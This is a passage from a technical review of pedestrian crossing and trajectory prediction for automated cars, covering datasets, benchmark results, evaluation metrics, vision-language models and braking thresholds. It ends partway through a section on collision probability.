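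A planner can multiply the probability that a pedestrian will cross by a path predictor's estimate of the chance that a crossing pedestrian will be in the car's path when it arrives. In the braking example, that chance is 88% when the pedestrian's position is uncertain by 0.3 m. If the probability of crossing is 60%, the overall chance is about 53%. Zhang and Berger describe networks that predict both intention and path from shared features, which saves computation, and others that use the predicted intention to refine the path.

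### The JAAD and PIE recordings

Most research on crossing prediction uses two dashcam video datasets. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced one of them, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which has 346 clips of 5 to 15 s, 286 from Europe and 60 from North America. Annotators drew boxes around the pedestrians in about 82,000 frames. For people crossing or close to the kerb, they also labelled walking and standing, looks longer than a second, shorter glances, nods, hand gestures and the driver's reaction. The current version has these labels for 686 people, of whom 495 crossed, and includes about 2,100 bystanders.

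PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) consists of six hours of video from Toronto in clear weather, with about 1,840 pedestrians, of whom 512 crossed in front of the car. It includes the car's measured speed, whereas JAAD only describes the speed in words, such as "slowing down".

Pedestrians who want to cross do not always do so. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, point out that someone who wants to reach a shop on the other side still wants to while waiting for traffic. For the PIE dataset, volunteers watched the clips and judged whether each person wanted to cross, and their averaged answers became the label. By this measure, 1,285 of 1,834 people wanted to cross, but only 499 of 1,781 crossed in front of the car. JAAD's annotators assigned an intention to cross to everyone except bystanders, so Rasouli and Kotseruba did not use those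 labels. Many papers say "intention" when they predict the action, which is the information a braking system needs.

### From video frames to a probability

In 2021, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, set the test that most later work follows. The predictor receives 16 frames (0.53 s), which end one to two seconds before the person starts to cross. If the person never crosses, the last frame in which they are visible takes the place of that moment. Their own network, PCPA, works as follows:

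1. The program cuts out an area 1.5 times the size of the pedestrian's box from each frame. A network that detects patterns in both space and time converts the 16 cut-outs into 256 numbers.
2. Another program, OpenPose, locates 18 body joints in each frame. These include the eyes, ears and nose, so they also indicate the head's direction.
3. The corners of the box give its position and size in each frame. The box grows as the car approaches, and moves sideways when the person walks across the view.
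4. The car's speed adds one number per frame.
5. Three small recurrent networks process the joints, the boxes and the speeds. An attention step gives more weight to the frames that matter most.
6. Another attention step weights the four kinds of input, and a final layer converts the result into a probability of crossing.

In the example, if the camera detects the pedestrian at the start, the 16 frames are complete 0.96 s before the pedestrian reaches the kerb and 0.62 s before the car's last chance to brake.

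The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The first row follows from the share of people who crossed in each test.

| Predictor | PIE | JAAD, people with behaviour labels |
|---|---|---|
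| Always the more common answer | 73% (0.50) | 62% (0.50) |
| One network, last frame only | 71% (0.60) | 59% (0.52) |
| Recurrent networks without attention (MultiRNN) | 83% (0.80) | 61% (0.50) |
| PCPA | 87% (0.86) | 58% (0.50) |

Of the two datasets, PCPA did well on PIE but no better than guessing on JAAD, where it had little training data and did not receive the car's speed. Adding the JAAD bystanders raised its accuracy to 85%, mostly because people far from the road are easy to classify. But the share of crossing pedestrians that three representative networks all missed rose from 3% to 10%.

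### Which inputs carry the result

The choice of image made little difference to PCPA's accuracy. On the PIE dataset, it was 86% with the image cropped to the pedestrian's bounding box, 87% with some surroundings included and 88% with the whole frame.

In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) measured how much each input contributes to the accuracy of five networks, including PCPA. They shuffled one input at a time between recordings of similar situations, so a network might receive one person's bounding box with another person's pose. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on PIE.

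| Shuffled input | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position and size of the box | 9.1 points |
| Car's speed | 5.1 points |
| Image around the pedestrian | 4.7 points |
| Body joints | 1.3 points |

This result contradicts several studies that found pose very important. The comparison favours the boxes because annotators had checked them, while an algorithm estimated the joints and often failed for distant or partly hidden people. The result therefore shows that joints add little at dashcam image quality, and posture might help more with better images.

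Rasouli and colleagues found in 2017 that walking and looking alone were poor predictors of whether a pedestrian would cross. A classifier that used only these cues was right in 39% of cases, and in 63% when it also received the street's width, signs and crossings. Always predicting that the pedestrian would cross would have been right in 74% of cases, since 234 of the 315 people in the test crossed.

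### When the driver has already braked

Humans drove the cars that recorded both datasets. A driver who notices that someone is about to cross slows down, so a low speed often means that the driver has already predicted the crossing. Azarmi and colleagues trained a network on the car's speed alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.83. PCPA reached 0.86 with all its inputs, in a slightly different test.

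An automated car has no human driver whose reactions the network can copy. If the car keeps its speed because the network predicts that the pedestrian will not cross, the steady speed makes the network more likely to predict the same at the next step.

Part of the link between vehicle speed and crossing exists because pedestrians react to cars. Using data from Boston, *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) found that people seem to take an increase in a car's time to arrival as a sign that it is safe to cross. A network trained on recordings cannot easily separate this effect from the driver's anticipation of a crossing.

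Rasouli and Kotseruba sorted the PIE test samples by the car's speed. The table shows the average precision of PedFormer, the best of their four networks. Random guessing would have an average precision equal to the share of samples in which the person crosses.

| Car's speed | Samples in which the person crosses | Other samples | PedFormer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 792 | 210 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
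| Up to 5 km/h | 170 | 189 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 5–10 km/h | 102 | 262 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 10–20 km/h | 87 | 748 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 20–30 km/h | 79 | 1,127 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Over 30 km/h | 25 | 667 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

PedFormer beat guessing at every speed, and its performance declined at higher speeds partly because pedestrians rarely cross in front of a fast car. But its precision of 0.16 above 30 km/h means that most of its warnings at those speeds would be false. Only 2% of the crossing samples were recorded above 30 km/h, while 63% were recorded from a stationary car, which has no need to brake.

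Azarmi and colleagues found the same weakness in dangerous situations. When the pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating (17 cases), the best of the five networks recognised 41% of the crossings and the others 12% to 29%. Eight cases matched the example, with a person crossing away from junctions and zebra crossings in front of a car at constant speed, and no network recognised more than three of them. These samples are too small to rank the networks, but they are the cases in which a car needs a warning.

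Predictions for the same pedestrian can also fluctuate. PedFormer classified 89% of samples correctly, but it was right in every sample for only 80% of pedestrians. A car that braked or released its brakes with each change would be uncomfortable to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a large network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It has learned about streets, gestures and traffic lights from general data, so it might need less training on crossings. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) lists several uses: prompting the model directly, using its internal features in a smaller network, and having it label training data for a smaller network.

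Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4V on 365 samples from JAAD, PIE and a third dataset. With a basic prompt, it was right in 54% of cases. Telling it to observe posture, limbs and body orientation raised this to 62%, and adding how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72%. They had refined the prompts on the same samples, so accuracy on new samples would probably be lower. The change in speed can also reveal the driver's reaction to the pedestrian.

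In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro short JAAD video clips with the pedestrian marked, along with the trend in the car's speed. With no special training, it predicted crossings one second ahead with 73% accuracy, compared with published figures of 57% for GPT-4V and 67% for GPT-4o. Its crossing predictions were right 96% of the time, but it missed 31% of the people who crossed. These numbers imply that about 80% of the people in the test crossed, so always answering "crossing" would have been more accurate. The older models' figures imply different shares, so the comparison between models is weak too.

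Vinkestijn and You trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion weights, on PIE. Their prompt lists seven cues to check: head and gaze, waiting, movement, crossing place, traffic light, other people, and the car's speed. They compared it with TrEP, a small network that receives only the pedestrian's box and the car's speed, and with a weighted average of the two models. Every predictor was trained only on PIE and used input from half a second of video. The table shows each predictor's AUC.

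| Predictor | PIE, 2 s ahead | PIE, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 2 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Vision-language model | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On the PIE dataset, the large model was no better than a network that takes no images as input, and adding it to TrEP helped only slightly. On the JAAD dataset, it was better than TrEP but still weak, and the four-second test has only 59 samples.

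For predictions two seconds ahead, removing the sentence about speed from the prompt lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.75, while removing the head-and-gaze cue left it at 0.86. With speed as the only cue, the AUC was 0.87. The model may be unable to detect where most people are looking, because Vinkestijn and You had to shrink each frame to 336 by 336 pixels, which makes distant heads tiny.

Crossing predictors have long performed poorly on datasets they were not trained on. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) tested PIE-trained networks on JAAD and JAAD-trained networks on PIE. All of them became much worse, and some did worse than random guesses that matched the share of people who cross. Newer networks such as *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) are also trained on both datasets together, but this does not show how a network would perform in a city that neither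 dataset covers.

Response time is another obstacle. In the example, 0.62 s remain after the 16 frames. The network in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) needs less than 6 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 cm. Zambare and colleagues uploaded their clips to Google's servers, but a car could not rely on a mobile connection for emergency braking. Vinkestijn and You ran their model on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A model a quarter of the size did almost as well when combined with TrEP, so smaller versions may be able to run on a car's computer. Until then, a vision-language model is better suited to advising the planner to slow down early.

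### What a look, or a missing look, means

People turn their head and eyes in a new direction before their body follows. Vinkestijn and You cite research in which more than 90% of pedestrians looked at the approaching car before they crossed at crosswalks without signals. In their own analysis of PIE, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their head turned towards the road four seconds before the event, compared with 37% of the others. About 27% of the people in their test crossed, so a head turned towards the road raises the probability of crossing from 27% to 42%, and a head turned elsewhere lowers it to 14%.

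The 14% who cross without facing the road are a safety problem because they may not know that a car is coming, yet a crossing predictor that uses gaze gives them a low probability of crossing. In the Bayesian network of Kooij and colleagues, not looking instead lowers the probability that the person will stop. Both can be right because they apply to different people. Someone standing with their back to the road is probably not going to cross, while someone already walking towards the kerb without looking is less likely to stop than someone who has seen the car.

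Signals other than looking are harder to use. JAAD has labels for nods and hand gestures, but a pedestrian can also communicate by waiting. Rasouli and colleagues write that people away from marked crossings usually wait until the driver reacts or a large enough gap appears. In the Boston data, pedestrians left themselves less time when vehicles were faster, which suggests that they judge gaps badly.

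Gaze can also improve a predicted path. Zabolotnii reports an average error of 0.97 m for the gaze-based velocity-obstacle predictor on the Tartu recordings, compared with 1.50 to 1.72 m for three neural networks limited to predicting one path. The predictor also used a map of where people can walk, so gaze may account for only part of the difference. In early tests of a newer network, camera features improved predictions very little.

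A car can fail to detect a pedestrian's look. The best classifier that Rasouli and colleagues trained in 2017 detected looking with an average precision of 80%, and many of its errors involved faces partly covered by clothes or sunglasses. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who cross look at the car, and the detector misses a fifth of those looks. It would then classify 28 people as not looking, although 18 of them did. Other pedestrians may not look until it is too late for the car to stop.

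Falsely detecting that a pedestrian has looked at the car is more dangerous than missing a real look, because the car may then predict that a person who never saw it will stop.

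## How predictors are tested, and how they compare with assuming constant velocity

Many papers on neural predictors compared a new network with older networks, or with a straight line fitted to the observed path, but left out the constant-velocity model. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) included it in tests on the ETH and UCY recordings, with the usual 3.2 s of observation and 4.8 s of prediction. Its constant-velocity model uses only a person's last two positions and needs no training.

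To compare with networks scored on the best of 20 predicted paths, Schöller and colleagues made a second version of the constant-velocity model that also draws 20 paths. Each path keeps the person's speed but turns the heading by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°.

| Predictor | Paths | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, a recurrent network | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
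| SR-LSTM, which links neighbouring pedestrians | 1 | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Constant acceleration | 1 | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |
| Constant velocity with random headings | Best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN | Best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie, a GAN that also receives images of the scene | Best of 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

The simple model had the lowest error in both groups, but its lead over RED comes almost entirely from the Hotel scene. Averaged over the other four scenes, its error is 0.42 m and RED's is 0.43 m. Social GAN beat the random headings on all three UCY scenes and did worse on ETH and Hotel. These results are closer to a tie than the averages suggest, but tying with a model that needs no training is still a poor result for the networks.

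### Why the networks gained so little

Schöller and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned which way people usually walk in the training scenes. In Hotel, most people walk up or down the image, while in the other scenes most walk across it. The researchers trained RED and a simple feed-forward network on raw coordinates, on displacements, and on displacements rotated by random angles. On Hotel, the average error of both networks was 1.59 m with raw coordinates, 0.45 m with displacements, and 0.30 m with rotated displacements. Over all five scenes, rotation reduced their errors to 0.41 m and 0.42 m, almost the same as the error from assuming constant velocity.

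Schöller and colleagues then measured how strongly each part of the observed path affects the prediction. The latest displacement accounted for 68% of the influence in the feed-forward network and 80% in RED, while the one before it accounted for about 8% in each. Successive displacements are so similar that the older ones add little. When they retrained both networks on the latest displacement alone, the errors were 1 cm lower than with the full history.

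Information about other people did not help either. With the past positions of the 12 nearest neighbours as input, RED's error rose from 0.41 m to 0.45 m. Even with the neighbours' true future positions, which no real predictor could have, the error was 0.44 m. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict or have little effect on most paths.

The evidence about scene habits is the strongest, because changing the training data removed most of the error. The conclusions about history and neighbours depend more on which recordings are used. For example, Snapshot, a small neural network for traffic scenes, reduced its average error by 8% when it received ten past positions instead of two. Recordings of a walkway without cars contain few situations in which one road user forces another to stop, and averaging over thousands of ordinary paths hides those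 few.

### What later networks achieved

Later networks have lower best-of-20 errors. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, reran several of them on ETH and UCY and measured 0.22 m for MemoNet, 0.23 m for AgentFormer and 0.26 m for Y-Net without its map. They also found that the error first published for Trajectron++ was too low because a bug had given the network data it should not have received. Correcting the bug raised the error from 0.19 m to 0.32 m.

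It is hard to say by how much these networks beat random headings, because the tests differ. Constant velocity has an error of 0.39 m in the study by Schöller and colleagues and 0.52 m in a later one. One likely reason is that the earlier study kept people who left the scene early, so some predictions covered less than 4.8 s. Random headings would probably also have an error above 0.28 m under the later rules, which would make the networks' advantage larger than it looks. The table in *Socialality Anchors* (2026) lists networks from 2021 and 2022 with errors of 0.18 to 0.29 m, but it doesn't include constant velocity.

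The networks' advantage over constant velocity disappears when each may predict only one path. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five networks this way, and none beat constant velocity. The best, Trajectron++, had an average error of 0.56 m, compared with 0.52 m for constant velocity. AgentFormer was the most accurate of the five when each could predict 20 paths, but second to last when limited to one.

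Much of the difference came from people who were standing still. All the networks tended to predict that these people would walk off, perhaps because the recordings contain few standing people, while constant velocity correctly predicted that they would stay where they were. Every predictor, including constant velocity, failed in the example Uhlemann and colleagues show of a person changing between standing and walking. They suggest a hybrid in which a network detects people who are standing or about to start or stop walking, and the constant-velocity model handles everyone else.

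They also timed the predictors on a data-centre graphics processor. The median time was 0.15 ms for constant velocity, 1.7 ms for the fastest network and 131 ms for Trajectron++. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 m in 131 ms.

The constant-velocity model estimates a pedestrian's speed from only two positions, so errors in a car's measurements distort the estimate. This weakness doesn't show up in clean recordings, but a car needs to filter its measurements before the model uses them.

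### How best-of-K rewards a wide fan

Suppose a person walks at 1.34 m/s. A predictor given only the person's speed and direction outputs 20 straight paths, 5° apart, from 47.5° to the left to 47.5° to the right. If the person continues at the same speed in any straight line within that fan, one of the paths is at most 2.5° off. That path's final error after 4.8 s is at most 0.28 m. Its average error is at most 0.15 m, lower than that of any network in the table of *Socialality Anchors*. Real people also change speed, which is why random headings have an average error of 0.28 m rather than 0.15 m.

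Six of the 20 paths end in the road, so a car that relied on them would have reason to slow down for everybody on the pavement. Another predictor might have learned that people here nearly always keep to the pavement, and put all 20 paths there. Its average error would be at most 0.15 m lower than the fan's if the person walked straight on, but about 1.2 m higher if the person turned by 20° and no path covered that turn. The fan therefore scores better on average unless turns are very rare.

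Finet and colleagues describe several alternatives to the best-of-K error at a single K. One plots that error for every K and uses the area under the curve, so that a predictor cannot score well only because K is large. Another, the average Mahalanobis distance, divides the error by the predicted spread. A companion measure gives the size of the spread, which would reveal a predictor that fans its guesses out widely.

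*DONUT* (2025), a paper on a predictor for road traffic, points out that scoring a single path favours an average of the possible futures. This is a fair objection to using single-path errors alone. The comparison with constant velocity still holds, because the networks do worse than constant velocity on a score they can be trained directly to improve.

The Argoverse 2 benchmark uses a compromise, described in *LANet* (2025). A predictor may offer six paths, each with a probability. The main score is the final error of the best path plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the predictor gave that path. If a predictor gives all six paths equal probability, the penalty is 0.69 m. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) treats choosing the paths as a separate step, in which a program picks them from the predicted distribution to suit whichever score applies. A benchmark ranking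 may therefore partly reflect how well each team chose its paths.

Argoverse 2 also counts a miss if no predicted path ends within 2 m of the person's true final position. This threshold is loose for a car that must decide whether to brake. In the example, a pedestrian who crosses at once and one who first waits at the kerb for 1.4 s are 1.9 m apart after 6 s. The car hits the first but passes before the second steps out, yet predicting one path when the pedestrian took the other would not count as a miss.

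### Scoring people together

The usual score uses the best predicted path for each person separately. Suppose two friends walk side by side and will either both turn left or both turn right. A predictor draws two futures. In one, the first friend turns left and the second turns right, and in the other they do the reverse. If both turn left, the score uses the first friend's path from one future and the second friend's from the other, so the error is zero even though neither future had them staying together.

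Weng and colleagues instead average the error over all pedestrians in each predicted future, then choose the future with the lowest average. If the left and right turns end 3 m apart, the friends' average final error is 1.5 m. Across the networks they tested, these joint errors were often about twice the usual ones.

| Network, best of 20 | Usual ADE | Joint ADE |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.22 m | 0.43 m |
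| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.38 m |
| View Vertically | 0.27 m | 0.41 m |
| Social GAN | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |

MemoNet drops from first place to third when each predicted future is scored for everyone in the scene together. The increase in error grows with the number of people, because one future has to be right for all of them. In the university scene, with about 26 people at a time, AgentFormer's error rises from 0.25 m to 0.62 m.

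Weng and colleagues also added the joint error to AgentFormer's training loss, which reduced that error by 7%. The share of people who collided with someone in the predictions fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, compared with 0.5% in the recordings. The usual error rose from 0.23 m to 0.25 m.

Predicting pedestrians jointly also affects braking. If each of two people at the kerb has a 50% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one steps out is 75% if they decide independently and 50% if they always make the same choice. A predictor that scores well on each person separately does not let the planner distinguish these cases.

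### Recordings from walkways and from cars

The nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Motion datasets were recorded from test cars and show people in traffic, unlike ETH and UCY. Their benchmarks also allow fewer predicted paths, with 5 or 10 on nuScenes and 6 on Argoverse 2. Waymo's benchmark includes joint scores. However, Uhlemann and colleagues note that evaluation on traffic datasets has mostly concerned vehicles, so a predictor can score well overall while predicting pedestrians poorly.

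Constant velocity does worse in traffic. For pedestrians in Argoverse 2, Snapshot's single predicted path had a 28% lower average error over 6 s than constant velocity. This is the clearest evidence that a network can improve on constant velocity without best-of-K scoring.

The advantage of learned predictors also depends on the prediction horizon. In *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning*, Toytziaridis, Falcone and Sjöberg (2022) used the drone recordings of intersections in Aachen to compare constant velocity with a small neural network and with a method that averages the movements of earlier road users at a similar position, speed and heading. All three did about equally well up to roughly 1.6 s. Beyond that, both learned methods were usually better, particularly at avoiding large errors. The 1.37 s in the braking example is within the range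 where the learned methods were hardly better than constant velocity.

Both learned methods received the person's position at the intersection, and they were trained and tested at the same intersection. Scene habits, which worsened the networks' predictions in Hotel, are useful there. A car that drives the same streets every day could benefit too, but it would need recordings from each street. Toytziaridis and colleagues found larger errors in places where few people had walked.

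They also warn about dividing recordings into training and test data. If two friends walk side by side and one is in the training data while the other is in the test data, the training data almost contains the path to be predicted. They therefore put each drone recording entirely in one set or the other.

### Replaying drives through a car's software in Tartu

Published prediction errors are usually measured on clean tracks with no limit on computing time. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) instead tested predictors by replaying raw sensor data from an automated Lexus through Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system. From more than 3,400 recordings, they chose 18 from the centre of Tartu that included many pedestrians and lasted 4 hours and 15 minutes in total. The software detected people in the lidar data,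 tracked them and predicted their paths while all its other modules ran on the same laptop. Each predictor had 0.4 s to finish before the next set of positions arrived.

In a later test, Zabolotnii used different recordings and a different detector and tracker, and added an RVO predictor that uses the pedestrian's gaze and a map. The table gives the average error in metres over 4.8 s for the best predicted path.

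| Predictor | First test: 1 path | 5 paths | 10 paths | Later test: 1 path | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – | – | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.72 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | Too slow | – | – | – |
| RVO with gaze and map | – | – | – | 0.97 | – | – |

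When limited to one predicted path, no network beat constant velocity in the first test. The errors were about three times as large as on the walkway recordings. Part of the reason is that the networks were trained on the ETH, UCY or Stanford drone recordings, because the Tartu tracks contained too many detection errors for training. The test therefore measures how well a network handles an unfamiliar city and noisy input, rather than the best its design could achieve. MUSE-VAE, the only network with a map, did worst, apparently because what it had learned from one map did not transfer to another.

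In the later test, the RVO predictor was far better than each network's single path. It also beat GATraj with five paths by less than a centimetre. Zabolotnii combined the RVO predictor's path with the best one from GATraj, which gave an error of 0.87 m. GATraj with ten paths had a lower error of 0.83 m, although Zabolotnii describes the pair as better than every network with many more paths. The published table has no row for constant velocity, the simplest model, so it does not show how much of its lead the RVO predictor would keep against that model.

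The map limits keep predicted pedestrians in places where people are allowed to walk. 98% of the RVO predictor's paths stayed there, compared with 92% to 96% for the networks. The limits could be dangerous in an emergency because a person who steps into the road between crossings is outside those places, so a braking system would need a second prediction without the limits.

Zabolotnii also tried the leapfrog diffusion model, which was built for speed, but found it too slow for real-time use in the car's software.

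### Counting the large errors

A predictor with a low average error can still make a few very wrong predictions. *SAIL* (2026) reports errors separately for the hardest 1% to 5% of cases on nuScenes and on ETH and UCY. Avineri and colleagues count how often the error exceeds 1 m and train their networks to avoid such errors. The networks observe 1.6 s of movement and predict 2.4 s ahead.

The loss is the squared error, multiplied by 1.2 whenever the predicted x or y coordinate is off by more than 1 m. The table shows its effect on an LSTM that receives only positions, followed by the result of a network that also receives the time to collision with nearby vehicles and the location of crossing areas. The test had 59,095 samples.

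| Network | ADE | FDE | Average error above 1 m | Final error above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary loss | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 samples | 7,521 samples |
| Positions only, weighted loss | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 samples | 6,033 samples |
| With time to collision and crossing areas, weighted loss | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 samples | 5,655 samples |

The weighted loss lowered the average error by 9.5% and the number of large average errors by 35%, without any new inputs. The extra inputs helped only after a separate part of the network compressed them. When Avineri and colleagues fed them directly into the LSTM, the average error rose to 1.56 m.

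The best network still misplaced the person by more than 1 m after 2.4 s in almost 10% of the samples. The researchers chose the 1 m limit and point out that it is not a boundary between safe and unsafe. The 1.6 s of observation is also longer than the 1.15 s that the car in the braking example has to decide.

All the data come from one intersection, where the researchers drew the crossing areas by hand, so the gains may not carry over to other streets. They assigned individual tracks at random to training and test data, so people walking together could be split between the two, a leak that Toytziaridis and colleagues describe. This would probably inflate the measured accuracy of all three networks. The study doesn't include a constant-velocity baseline, so it shows what the weighted loss adds to an LSTM but not whether the LSTM predicts better than assuming constant velocity.

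### Does a lower error make the car safer?

Suppose that, at the last moment when the car can still brake in time, one predictor places the pedestrian in the example 0.5 m too far along the kerb and another places them 0.4 m too close to the pavement. The first error is larger, but the car still brakes because the predicted position is in its path. With the second, the predicted position is 2 cm outside the path, so the car doesn't brake and hits the pedestrian.

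Recorded data have a further limitation, which Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the dynamics gap in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* In real driving, a prediction changes what the car does, which changes what people do, but in a recording the car's movement is fixed. If the human driver slowed down and the pedestrian then crossed, a prediction that the pedestrian would wait counts as an error, even though a car that relied on this prediction would have kept its speed and the pedestrian might have waited.

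To measure this gap, Tran and colleagues tested eight predictors in a simulated car among pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, with 50 scenes for each. They scored the driving on how often the car came within 1 m of someone, its speed and its smoothness. If accuracy led directly to good driving, the correlation between prediction error and driving score would be −1. With errors from recorded data, their figures imply a correlation of about 0 for a simple planner and about +0.65 for a more advanced one, so with the advanced planner, the car tended to drive better when its predictor was less accurate. With errors measured inside the simulation, where other road users reacted to the car, the correlations were about −0.77 for the simple planner and −0.51 for the advanced one.

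Much of the remaining difference came from computing time. The table shows the advanced planner's driving score (higher is better) when it had to run in real time and when it had 30 times as long to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.64 | 0.77 |
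| LaneGCN, a graph network with a map | 24 ms | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Nearest recorded paths | 224 ms | 0.53 | 0.69 |

A planner that tries out many possible futures calls the predictor repeatedly, so even 10 ms per call is slow. The correlations are rough because they are based on only eight predictors. The simulated car also received everyone's exact position, which particularly helps the constant-velocity model.

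*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving, and that some networks with up to 86% fewer weights led to driving that was as good or better. Driving also depended on whether a predictor's successive outputs agreed with each other, whereas in the simulations of Tran and colleagues, such consistency had little connection with driving. The two teams used different planners, which may explain the difference, since a planner that builds closely on its previous plan would be harmed more by sudden changes in the predictions.

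The pattern also appears for networks that plan the car's own path. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (a median of 1.2 m away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 m). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems and found that a score on recorded data ranked them almost as a reactive simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The score multiplies checks of whether the plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, and does not include distance from the human path.

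The strongest evidence for using the usual error measures comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh and colleagues found that simulated driving failures fell along with prediction error as they trained larger networks. They note that the studies with the opposite result compared different kinds of models, while theirs differed only in size and training. The two findings are compatible. Lower error is a reasonable sign of progress within one family of networks, but a poor basis for choosing between a network and the constant-velocity model.

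In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) propose a score that combines a predictor's accuracy with how many of a road user's possible directions it covers, weighting the two according to how critical the scene is. In their simulations, ranking predictors by this score more closely matched how well the car drove.

Tests in which other road users react to the automated vehicle are harder to run. Zabolotnii tried to make the Tartu replays reactive, but the results varied so much between runs that they would have been very hard to reproduce. In a simulator, the pedestrians must follow some model of how people walk, and a predictor that resembles this model will score better there than on the road.

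## From a predicted path to a decision to brake

A planner has to turn a predicted path into an action, such as braking hard, slowing a little or driving on. The simplest rules compare one number with a threshold, while other methods also use the uncertainty of the prediction.

### Thresholds on time and on braking

A rule based on time to collision (TTC) triggers braking when the TTC falls below a fixed limit. To stop in time, a car needs a TTC of at least t + v/(2a), where t is the reaction time, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. With the example's 0.5 s and 8 m/s², this minimum is 1.0 s at 30 km/h, 1.4 s at 50 km/h and 1.7 s at 70 km/h. With a fixed limit of 1.4 s, the car therefore brakes 0.4 s earlier than necessary at 30 km/h, while at 70 km/h it brakes too late and hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h.

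A limit on the braking still required adapts to the speed. If the car is a distance d from the crossing point, it needs a deceleration of

v² / (2·(d − v·t))

The required deceleration is 3.4 m/s² at the start of the braking example and rises as the car approaches. The table shows what happens if the car brakes at its full 8 m/s² once the required deceleration reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Time from now | Car, if the pedestrian walks on | Deceleration the pedestrian would need to stop at the kerb |
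|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.28 s | Stops with 12 m to spare | 0.6 m/s² |
| 6 m/s² | 0.86 s | Stops with 4 m to spare | 1.1 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² | 1.15 s | Only just stops | 2.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s² | 1.33 s | Hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h | 4.0 m/s² |

If the threshold for braking is low, the car brakes while the pedestrian can still stop easily, so it will often brake unnecessarily. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary braking because the car waits until few pedestrians could still stop, but by then it can no longer avoid those who keep walking.

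Because real emergencies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate causes a lot of unnecessary braking. If one in 10,000 encounters would end in a collision without braking, a system with false alarms in 1% of the others brakes unnecessarily about 100 times for each real emergency. At that false-alarm rate, the models of Roth and colleagues still missed most collisions when predicting 1.5 s ahead.

How many needless stops are acceptable depends on their consequences, including the risk that the car behind hits the braking one. If a designer considers one collision as bad as R needless stops, the car should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/(1 + R). For R = 99 the threshold is 1%, so the car makes an emergency stop for someone with a 5% chance of crossing, even though 19 out of 20 such stops are needless.

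### Limiting the probability of a collision

Roth and colleagues calculate the probability of a collision from the predicted distributions of the car's and the pedestrian's positions. The difference between two normally distributed positions is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. They integrate this distribution over all the differences at which the car and the pedestrian would overlap.

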